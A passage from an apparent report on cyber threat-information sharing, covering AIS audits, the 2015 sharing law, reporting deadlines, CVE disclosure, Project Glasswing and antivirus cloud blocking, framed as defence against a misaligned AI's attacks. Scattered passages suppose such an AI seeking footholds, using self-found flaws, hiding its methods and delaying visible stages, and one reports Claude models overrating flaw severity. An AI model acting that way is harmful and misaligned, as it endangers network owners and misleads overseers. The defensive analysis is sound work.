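These experiments show that machines can already do much of the routine work of issuing and acting on a warning in minutes. Sandboxes can run a suspicious file and extract the addresses it contacts, a sharing center can score and publish an indicator in a minute or two, and recipients can block low-regret indicators about a minute later. In the invented example from the section on models, where attempts double every 10 minutes, the attacker would make about 1,230 attempts if it took three minutes to protect other defenders. If it took the eight hours that agencies needed with human approval, the attacker would be able to reach all 100,000 targets.

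The three-minute figure applies only when a sensor or member has already supplied a suspicious indicator. It doesn't include the time it takes to notice a new kind of attack or recognize that several harmless-looking alerts are related. Language models can speed up the next stage by extracting indicators, proposing techniques and removing private details, but the September 2026 pilots do not show that they can do this reliably enough to publish the results unchecked. A faster tool also can't help if a vendor withholds the information for two days or never shares it.

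*Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* (2026) proposes automating more of the process. Its framework would compare live telemetry from organizations in different sectors, look for coordinated attacks and isolate affected parts of their networks in under two seconds. This would address a weakness of ordinary indicator sharing, in which one organization usually has to recognize an attack before it can warn the others. But participants would have to provide telemetry continuously and let a shared system disconnect parts of their networks. The trials at banks and state governments required participants to trust the automation only to block individual addresses, domains and files, and many still kept a person involved in the decisions.

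## Audits of government programs and sector centers

The trials at banks and state governments involved a handful of volunteers. Since 2016 the US government has offered a similar exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which is free and open to any company, public body or foreign partner. Participants sign an agreement and connect a server, which trades indicators with CISA's server in real time. Separate defenders would need roughly this kind of system to learn together from a misaligned AI's first attacks.

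The 2015 sharing law also required inspectors general, the government's internal auditors, to review such sharing every two years. Their reports record how many defenders took part and what they thought of the warnings.

### How AIS lost most of its participants

The table's figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the inspector general's office (DHS OIG) at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The last column includes some "defensive measures", such as signatures for detecting an attack.

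| Year | Participants | Of which federal | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 33 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 33 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 45 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 52 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 21 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 18 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 17 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 18 | 10.3 million |

From 2020 to 2022, the number of AIS participants fell from 304 to 135, and the number of indicators fell by 93%. These declines had different causes. By 2021, half of the participants had left, but indicators had fallen by only 18%. The next year, AIS lost 15 more participants, but indicators fell by 92% because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million of them stopped sharing. The agency had security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat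 sharing system after watchdog report*. The inspector general did not name the agency or specify the concerns.

The reasons participants left are less clear. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep them. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without giving a reason, and at least one major organization learned of the program only through its own research. But the largest loss of participants came before that pause. A lack of staff doesn't explain the loss well either, because AIS had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018, when participation was growing.

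The number of indicators is also a poor measure of how well AIS works. DHS OIG's earlier review, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), could not validate CISA's count for 2020, the starting point for the 93% fall. The yearly totals also appear to count many indicators twice, because they add together AIS's collection for federal agencies and its collection open to all participants. In 2024 a single company supplied 83% of the federal collection and 89% of the public one, which is about 4.4 million indicators in each case, presumably the same ones.

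That company accounts for nearly all of the recovery in 2024. Without it, the public collection would have contained about 550,000 indicators, compared with 514,000 the year before. The company runs a cybersecurity platform and passes on indicators from its customers, so it may represent many defenders. AIS would still lose all their indicators at once if the company withdrew, as the federal agency did in 2022.

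A misaligned AI's first victims can warn others through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) only if they contribute indicators to it. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) reports that only two of 188 participants shared any in 2017, and nine of 252 in 2018. The rest only received them, as the economic models of free riding would predict. Most of the indicators came from government agencies.

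The 105 AIS participants in 2024 were only those with a direct connection. More defenders than that receive AIS indicators, because ISACs and commercial security products can pass them on.

When the inspector general asked in 2025 what would happen to AIS if the 2015 sharing law expired that September, CISA had no final plan. AIS cost about $1 million a month to run, or more than $110,000 a year for each directly connected participant. CISA replied that it had no immediate plans to close the service and would finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 30, 2026. It also planned to move AIS into a broader platform that would include commercial threat feeds.

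### Context, secrecy and delay

For the 2020 review, the auditors asked 17 participants about the quality of the indicators. Eleven said the indicators lacked the background needed to choose a response. Some had received false positives, and six had to look up more information elsewhere. Four federal agencies called the program effective or helpful, but only one of the seven companies did. The companies' view matters because companies are likely to be among the first victims of an AI that attacks widely. The 2022 review again found that most indicators came with too little context.

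Secrecy is one reason for the missing context. When indicators came from classified sources, CISA's analysts removed the secret parts and released the rest, but the explanation of why an address was suspicious could remain classified. Part of this process was also manual in 2017 and 2018. Analysts received classified indicators by email and typed them in, because there was no automatic transfer between the top-secret system and the unclassified one.

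CISA also shared classified indicators directly with a few approved companies through a separate program. It shared 13,163 in 2020, 2,315 in 2023 and none in 2024. It had concluded that the technology and labor costs outweighed any success the indicators might bring. If an intelligence agency detected a misaligned AI's campaign first, it might therefore have to declassify its evidence before most defenders could use it.

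CISA has since tried to improve quality. An upgrade in March 2022 moved AIS to the current version of STIX, and CISA now attaches a score to each indicator so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones. Participants told CISA they could handle the volume but had trouble picking out what was relevant to their sector. Many commercial security tools also don't fully support the current standards, so a recipient may get an indicator in real time but have no automatic way to load it into a firewall.

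The inspector general judged the indicators in its samples to be timely, but this is weak evidence about time to protection. The latest sample contained 34 indicators from two years in which AIS distributed more than 11 million. The 2025 review describes this sample as random in one place and as chosen by judgment in another. Even a random sample of 34 with none late would be consistent with about 8% of all indicators being late. The inspector general also did not report the delay in minutes or hours. CISA officials describe distribution as real-time, except that software holds anything that might contain personal information for a person to check. A first victim's report of a phishing email is full of names and addresses, so it seems more likely to wait for that check than a list of servers.

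The auditors had trouble reaching participants too. In the latest review, they asked 135 participants for feedback and heard from 10, all private organizations. The non-federal participants they interviewed found AIS useful, but participants who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

### What the 2015 sharing law protects

When a bank wants to send a competitor the address of a server that attacked it, its lawyers may worry that a customer will sue over the data in the warning, that regulators will treat the exchange as collusion, or that the document will later come out in court or through a public-records request. The 2015 sharing law addresses all three worries. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report, explains that the law protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share threat information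 with one another or with the government, and exempts that information from disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information from what they share. Warnings sent outside Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) can also qualify for these protections.

The protection covers the act of sharing, but a customer can still sue the bank over the breach itself, which may be what the bank fears most.

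The law originally ran for ten years. It then lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Congress revived it both times with short extensions. In September 2026, a temporary funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

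Few politicians object to the law itself. The dispute is over an amendment that would bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants it in return for a long-term renewal. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored a ten-year extension without the amendment and calls Paul "the impediment" in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's senior cyber officials also want to extend the law without the amendment.

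The House included a ten-year extension in the annual defense bill it passed on July 22, 2026. The Senate's version, which failed a procedural vote on July 14, has no extension. In November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House's provision, arguing that AI systems can now exploit flaws at machine speed and that defenders need legal certainty to share just as fast. The dispute was still unresolved in late November.

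### Whether sharing fell during the lapses

CRS had warned that companies might become less willing to share without the law's protections. During the first lapse, in-house professionals said that executives were reconsidering what to disclose, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks*. An opinion piece in CyberScoop claimed that the number of indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70% and that several ISACs were sending alerts 24 to 48 hours late. Alerts that late would be useless against a fast attacker, but the piece attributed its figures to "preliminary data" that it did not identify.

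Daniel, the Cyber Threat Alliance's president, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. These accounts don't necessarily conflict. The alliance's members already have agreements with one another and a commercial reason to share, so they may be the last to stop. Daniel was also describing the whole period without a long-term law, and a short-term extension was in force for most of that period.

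Even a confirmed fall in warnings in October 2025 would be hard to attribute to the law's lapse. The federal government shut down as that first lapse began, and the main sharing center for state and local governments had just lost its last federal money. Any of the three events could have reduced the flow of warnings. The lapse in early 2026 would be a cleaner test, but it lasted only a few days, which was probably too short for most companies to change their practices.

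*Cybersecurity* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that policies and actions under the law had contributed positively to sharing between federal agencies and others. The law might still matter less than its supporters suggest, because AIS participation halved between 2020 and 2021 while the law's protections were fully in force. But AIS is only one of the channels the law covers.

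The law predates generative AI and doesn't mention AI. This should make little difference to an ordinary victim of a misaligned AI, because the law defines a threat indicator by what it reveals about an attack, such as a method of defeating a security control. A control server's address fits that definition whether a person or an AI is directing the attack. It is less clear whether the definition covers evidence from inside an AI system, such as records of what a model was asked to do. Daniel thinks the current definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to add, for example, distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers.

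GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities, several of whom named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, they thought uncertainty about liability was a major reason organizations hesitate to share information about AI tools.

GAO lists 16 policy options, including better threat sharing and a requirement for human authorization of consequential actions that an AI system initiates in defending a network. These two options could conflict, since waiting for human approval caused most of the remaining delay in the financial trial. The conflict would be smaller if "consequential" excluded low-regret blocking.

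### Sector centers and the loss of federal money

AIS has no separate collections for individual sectors. CISA officials told the inspector general that some federal agencies may share only with eligible organizations in their own sector, so AIS doesn't suit them. ISACs can meet that need, but the inspector general's reviews cover AIS, not ISACs, so there is no comparable series of figures on how many ISAC members contribute.

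The best-documented center is MS-ISAC, which serves state and local governments. Before it began charging for membership in June 2025, only about 32% of its more than 13,000 members received threat intelligence, and under 3% received it through an automated exchange.

These figures allow a rough estimate of a, the share of remaining targets that apply a warning in time. In the earlier example with 75,000 remaining targets, sharing stopped 15,000 attempts because half of the targets applied the warning. If every target were like the center's members, sharing would stop about 9,700 attempts if all those with any feed acted in time, and about 800 if only those with an automated feed did. Even 800 is generous, since nearly all the members with an automated feed still relied on people to act. Security vendors would still protect some of the other targets.

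The center then lost its federal funding, according to a timeline on the website Security Careers Help. In March 2025, CISA cut $10 million, about half of the center's budget. In August, the Department of Homeland Security barred state and local governments from spending the department's cybersecurity grants on the center's services. The remaining federal money ended on September 30, when CISA's agreement with the nonprofit that runs the center ended.

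A membership fee limits the center's warnings to those that can pay, but it doesn't solve free riding, because paying members may still contribute no warnings. A small town that leaves stops receiving warnings, and others lose whatever it would have reported. Losing the town's reports may matter little in ordinary times, because a town without security staff rarely has much to report. It could matter more if a misaligned AI started with weakly defended networks to gain computers for later attacks. Whether an AI would do that is a guess, though human attackers often look for easy targets.

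Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had also been sending fewer alerts since the law first expired. He attributed the drop to reduced staff and funding.

### What a reporting deadline can do

Governments can also order victims to report. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require certain organizations to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These requirements take effect only once CISA issues a detailed rule. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and the White House began reviewing the rule on October 1, 2026.

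The European Union's NIS2 directive, which member states were supposed to write into national law by October 2024, requires a wide range of important organizations to report significant incidents. An organization must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month after that. In the early warning, it mainly states whether the incident looks malicious or could affect other countries. It has to include indicators of compromise only in the 72-hour notification, and only if it has them.

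The formula from the section on models shows which attackers these deadlines could help against. The table assumes that a victim reports at the deadline, that the authority warns everyone at once, and that the other invented values are unchanged (100,000 targets, a transfer of 0.4, and half of the remaining targets applying the warning).

| Attacker | Attempts stopped, 24-hour report | Attempts stopped, 72-hour report |
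|---|---|---|
| Attempts double every 10 minutes; one in 1,000 reported | 0 | 0 |
| Steady 1,000 attempts an hour; one in 1,000 reported | 15,000 | 5,400 |
| Attempts double every week; one in 20,000 reported | about 15,600 | about 14,600 |

Neither deadline helps against the fastest attacker, which reaches every target in a little over an hour. When one attempt in 1,000 is reported, a 24-hour report arrives in time to protect anyone only if the number of attempts takes more than about 3.6 hours to double. For a 72-hour report, the doubling time must be almost 11 hours. The shorter deadline helps most against the steady attacker, nearly tripling the number of attempts stopped. Waiting the extra two days makes little difference against the quiet attacker.

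The assumption that the authority warns everyone at once is optimistic, because CISA would first have to turn each report into a warning and send it out, perhaps through AIS and its 105 direct participants. CRS contrasts the 2015 sharing law, under which many parties exchange information continually, with the incident rule, under which victims occasionally send one-way reports to the government. However, victims can report before the deadline, and one that wants help may call within minutes.

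Organizations may also ignore a duty that nobody enforces, as Laube and Böhme's model of audits and fines predicts. In January 2016, the White House told federal agencies to participate actively in AIS. The number of agencies doing so rose to 52 by 2020 but had fallen to 21 a year later.

Late reports can still help organizations find an intruder already in their systems. An authority that receives reports from hospitals, banks and power companies might also notice that seemingly unrelated incidents have the same cause. This matters most against an AI that attacks slowly enough for each victim to mistake it for an ordinary criminal.

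## The record of vulnerability disclosure

Victims often keep quiet about break-ins, but researchers and software makers publish tens of thousands of software flaws every year. These warnings should be useful to many other defenders, but they protect only those who install the patch, and attackers can read them too.

### From a private report to a patched computer

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software, and they reproduce the problem and write a fix. An organization authorized to issue CVE numbers, often the software's maker, assigns one to the flaw. The maintainers then release the fix with a public notice, and the CVE entry appears.

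Finders set a deadline for disclosure because a software maker might otherwise delay a patch indefinitely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's program for finding flaws, describes the industry convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after discovering it. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder publishes the details about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

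After publication, analysts at NIST may add a severity score and a list of affected products to the entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). This step, called enrichment, helps scanning software identify which of an organization's machines have the flaw. If CISA has evidence that someone is exploiting the flaw, it adds it to its KEV catalog. Each user still has to install the patch.

A KEV entry records that somebody is exploiting a flaw, whereas a CVE entry records only that the flaw exists. KEV entries are therefore closer to a warning based on a misaligned AI's first attacks, but they are also much rarer. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck, which keeps its own, larger catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, added one for about every 70 CVEs published in the first half of 2026.

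### Twice as many flaws in one year

The CVE system gives publicly known software flaws common numbers. Without them, two defenders could discuss the same flaw without realizing it. In April 2025 the system came within a day of losing its funding. MITRE, which runs it for the US government, warned that its contract was about to expire, and CISA then extended the contract.

Europe has since gained two alternatives. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a public vulnerability database in May 2025, and Luxembourg's CIRCL started a numbering scheme that doesn't depend on a central issuer. Both also list exploited vulnerabilities, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, includes their lists alongside those of CISA and VulnCheck.

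The US system kept running, but the number of CVEs has more than doubled. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Zero Day Clock had counted about 58,000 by the end of August. If these counts are comparable, about 40,000 more appeared in the next two and a half months, or over 500 a day.

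Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Few CVE entries credit an AI, so this is an informed estimate. Some of the growth also comes from more organizations being able to issue CVE numbers, and from some vendors reporting their flaws more thoroughly than others. The Linux developer gregkh posted figures showing 2,308 CVEs for Linux and 284 for Apple in the first half of 2026, and hoped that other vendors would start reporting all of theirs.

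In April 2026 NIST gave up its aim of analyzing every CVE for the NVD. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST moved backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", as The Hacker News (2026) reports. It also stopped routinely scoring the severity of flaws that the issuer of the CVE number had already scored.

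Users can email NIST to ask it to analyze a particular flaw, but they first have to know that the flaw matters to them. If their scanning software depends on the NVD's product lists, it may miss a flaw that NIST hasn't enriched. The change therefore reduces the official backlog but doesn't make the warnings more complete.

### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Estimates of the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation range from one day to several months, partly because they measure from different starting points. VulnCheck measures from when the CVE entry is published to the earliest evidence of exploitation. Its median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

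Carrier Management (2026) quotes a much shorter figure from Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future, who says that the average time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. The article doesn't specify the event from which this time is measured. Cornelißen cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike, which measures from the publication of code that demonstrates an attack, that 88% of attacks using such code began within 48 hours. CrowdStrike's figure excludes flaws for which nobody published code.

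The table gives the full distribution from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). It covers vulnerabilities that VulnCheck identified as exploited for the first time in each period. The first row includes two vulnerabilities from each period that had no published CVE entry.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
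| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

The share exploited by the end of the first month hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, although more of these attacks came after publication instead of before it. The median fell largely because attackers exploited fewer flaws that had been public for over two years.

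Some flaws exploited on or before publication were already publicly known. Garrity, who compiles the figures, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that some had appeared in a public advisory but received a CVE number only after attackers had used them. The figures can also err in the other direction, because VulnCheck can record only exploitation that somebody noticed, and an attacker who avoids notice makes the measured time to exploitation too long.

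In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities grew by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of CVEs grew by 45%. Garrity concluded that exploitation was not keeping pace with discovery, but warned that it might catch up. It may have done so since. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's catalog had 495 additions by the end of June and 1,363 by mid-November. If VulnCheck counted both the same way, the monthly rate more than doubled, and exploited flaws remained at about 1.4% of a much larger total.

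### Who reports exploitation and who patches

A few organizations with many sensors provide most of the first reports of exploitation. VulnCheck identified 79 sources that were the first to report exploitation of at least one of the 495 vulnerabilities of early 2026. Six of them were first for 267. Two of the six, Patchstack and Wordfence, specialize in protecting WordPress websites. CISA was first for only 19.

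CISA's catalog also leaves out many flaws that attackers are using. VulnCheck puts real vulnerable machines, called "canaries", on the internet to attract attacks. It saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities on these machines, and CISA had added only 12 of the 61 to its catalog when Garrity wrote. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the catalog in 2026 by November 27, 45% more than its figure for 2025. That is still about a quarter of VulnCheck's total.

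Most of the flaws that VulnCheck saw on its canaries were not yet in CISA's KEV list. An organization that waits for CISA's list would have had no warning of these flaws from the list.

A CISA directive of June 2026 tells federal agencies how quickly to patch. The deadline depends on four questions:

- Can attackers reach the affected machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
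- Does the attack give partial or full control of the machine?

In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is inside.

Three days is demanding, since owners took about 11 days to fix half of the servers vulnerable to Code Red. Some machines go unpatched for years. In early 2026, 11% of newly exploited vulnerabilities had been public for more than four years, and attackers would have had little reason to use them if almost everyone had installed the patches.

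### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to find and fix software flaws before attackers had AI models good enough to find them. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, so they could search their own software. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

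After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws in all, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can check only the flaws in open-source software, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without announcing it. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) tracks the open-source flaws, and the table shows its counts for November 2.

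| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The shortage of reviewers causes the first delay. Six security firms reproduce the findings, judge their severity and write reports. They had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates. Of the 6,009 they confirmed, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers with the firms' reports. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without this check, some of them at the maintainers' request.

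Maintainers, many of them volunteers, are the second bottleneck. By May, several had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said then that a serious bug took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can include only patched bugs, and 75 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported had been patched.

The figures since May give a rough idea of how long the others take. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches. Openwall (2026) quotes these figures and notes that Anthropic uses "disclosed" here to mean reported to maintainers, not made public. Even if all 629 patches known to Anthropic in November fixed flaws from that first group, about 60% of the group would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Not all of these are unfixed flaws, since some reports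 were duplicates or mistaken, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone.

Companies that fixed their own code moved much faster. Customers of an Anthropic security product used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. This suggests that the open-source delay comes mostly from maintainers' limited time and the need to coordinate with strangers, and less from the difficulty of writing fixes.

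### The dispute over what Glasswing achieved

Critics doubt both the number of fixes and the quality of the findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixed flaws, with only 15 new fixes since September, in Anthropic's ledger, a list that records each finding in coded form and reveals details later. The dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. The ledger alone therefore seems to understate progress, but the mismatch gives outsiders a reason to distrust both counts.

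The objection about quality is stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings the firms reviewed were real, but this includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Claude also tended to exaggerate severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Maintainers who sort reports by Claude's severity ratings may spend time on minor bugs before they get to a dangerous one.

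Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, separates finding flaws from writing exploits for them. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Disclosures rose steeply after the project began, and *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 serious ones from notable organizations in June, roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

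Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which would save human time, now scarce. Garrity's later comparison with maintainers' ratings casts doubt on whether it judges severity better.

There is little sign so far that attackers prefer flaws found by AI. Of 1,061 such flaws that Garrity had identified by mid-2026, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. By November they had exploited two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. But many of these CVEs were only months old, and exploitation often starts later.

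Since October 26, 2026, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where more people can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of the reports it had received in recent years were below high severity. But attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix exists, and they can also combine minor flaws. Two Glasswing partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, saw Mythos Preview chain several into a serious attack.

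### How attackers learn from patches

An attacker can find a flaw by comparing the code before and after a patch, then write an exploit for machines that don't have the patch yet. With open-source software, the corrected code may be visible even before the official notice. Turning patches into exploits used to take a skilled person's time, which limited how many patches attackers could study. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview often produced exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, even with minimal information about the vulnerability.

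A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why exploit speed matters. Let E be the time from the publication of a patch to a working exploit, and h the time in which half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive the patch. The share still vulnerable when the exploit is ready is

u = 2^(−E/h)

| Time for half of the remaining machines to be patched | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 1 day | Exploit after 1 hour |
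|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 15% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 3 days | 0.1% | 79% | 99% |
| 6 hours | almost none | 6% | 89% |

The first row roughly matches the pace of patching after Code Red. At that pace, an attacker who needs a month finds 15% of machines still vulnerable, and one who needs a day finds 94%. The formula underestimates how many machines stay vulnerable in later weeks, because real patching slows down once the careful owners have finished.

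Keeping the flaw secret would leave every machine vulnerable, but the attacker could use the flaw only after finding it independently. Let c be the chance that the attacker finds it in the same time. Publication leaves fewer machines exposed on average only if u is less than c. If u is 94%, secrecy looks better unless the attacker is almost certain to find the flaw, but at 6%, publication is better even if the attacker has only a 10% chance of finding it.

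This comparison is biased toward secrecy because it stops when the exploit is ready. After that, publication lets more machines receive the patch every day, whereas an unpublished flaw stays open until someone else finds it. Still, the calculation shows that publication becomes safer as patching speeds up and riskier as exploit writing does.

A misaligned AI as skilled as the best models could have a high c, which strengthens the case for publication. Glasswing provides some indirect evidence that c could be high. Anthropic marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its ledger as duplicates of its own other findings, so its models often found the same flaw more than once. An attacker using a similar model might find many of those flaws too. The duplicates don't give a value for c, because Anthropic may have scanned the same code repeatedly, which an attacker might not do. In 18 other cases, someone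 had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

When an attacker is already using a flaw, c is 1 for that attacker, and publishing the flaw tells it only that defenders have noticed. Other attackers may still learn from the warning. A quick public warning is therefore easier to justify for an exploited flaw than for one that only its finder is known to have discovered.

A misaligned AI could also avoid this race by using only flaws that it found itself. Defenders would then have to trace a break-in back to the flaw, report it to the maker and wait for a patch. Defenders do detect such attacks by humans. In the first half of 2026, they identified up to 116 vulnerabilities that attackers had begun exploiting on or before the day their CVEs were published. But that count excludes flaws that attackers used unnoticed, and an AI might be better than people at hiding which flaw it had used.

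## Automatic protection inside security vendors' networks

A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and a shared indicator helps only those who load it into their software. Customers of antivirus and similar products can leave both jobs to the vendor. When they install the product, they agree once to send telemetry and accept the blocks the vendor sends back. The product can then report an attack without anyone having to decide whether to report it or a lawyer having to read the report first.

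Security vendors' networks are the best working example of pooled detection. They also avoid most free riding, because the program that protects a customer also collects that customer's evidence, unless the customer turns collection off. IBM planned something similar in the 1990s with its digital immune system, but most customers would have waited up to a day for an update. A modern product can check a file with the vendor's servers while the user waits for it to open.

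### From one file to a block for everyone

On October 24, 2017, ransomware known as Bad Rabbit began to spread in Russia and Ukraine. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) follows it through Windows Defender, the company's antivirus program:

1. At 11:17 a.m., a user in St. Petersburg downloaded what looked like an update for the Flash media player. Defender scanned the file, rated it suspicious and sent a description of it to Microsoft's cloud service.
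2. Several machine-learning models in the cloud also rated it suspicious, but not enough to block it. The service told the PC to lock the file and upload a copy.
3. Within seconds, a neural network examined the copy and put the probability of malware at 81.6%. Microsoft required 90%, to avoid blocking legitimate programs, so Defender let the file run.
4. Meanwhile, a sandbox ran the uploaded copy and recorded what it changed. With this evidence, a neural network raised the probability to 90.7%.
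5. The service now treated the file as malicious. Any other PC that encountered it had only to send its hash to receive an instruction to block it.

The ransomware hit nine Defender customers in four countries before Defender blocked it for the tenth, who downloaded it 14 minutes after the first. The verdict may have been ready earlier, so the process took at most 14 minutes.

In the invented example from the section on models, there were 1,000 attempts before anyone raised a warning, whereas here all the evidence came from the first attempt. A lower threshold could have protected the first victim too, and Microsoft lets organizations choose one if they can tolerate more false alarms.

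### Emotet and Dofoil

Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a wave of banking malware that began on a PC in North Carolina at 12:46 a.m. on February 3. A small model on the PC recognized the malware from a simulated run and sent a summary to the cloud. At least nine of the 30 or so models there also classified it as malware, and the reply came back in a fraction of a second. In the next 30 minutes the campaign targeted more than 1,000 potential victims, and Defender protected them all.

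Pooling helped less here than with Bad Rabbit. The models had learned from older malware, so they would presumably have blocked later attempts even without data from the first.

The Dofoil outbreak of March 6, 2018, was much larger. According to Microsoft's *Behavior monitoring combined with machine learning spoils a massive Dofoil coin mining* (2018), Defender flagged the unusual way the malware kept itself running on a PC, and cloud models began blocking it within milliseconds. Microsoft's staff learned of the outbreak from an automatic alert minutes later. Defender blocked more than 80,000 copies at first and recorded over 400,000 in the next 12 hours, 73% of them in Russia. The company also began pushing an emergency update straight to customers' machines within 15 minutes of identifying the outbreak.

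Microsoft later found that the attackers had started in mid-February by tampering with an update for MediaGet, a file-sharing program. The altered version was 98% similar to the real one and worked normally, but it contained a backdoor. About three weeks later, the attackers used the backdoor to try to install Dofoil on hundreds of thousands of computers. Defender blocked most of these attempts on first encounter, and Microsoft traced them to the tampered update. A misaligned AI that wanted footholds instead of cryptocurrency might delay the conspicuous stage until it had all the footholds it needed.

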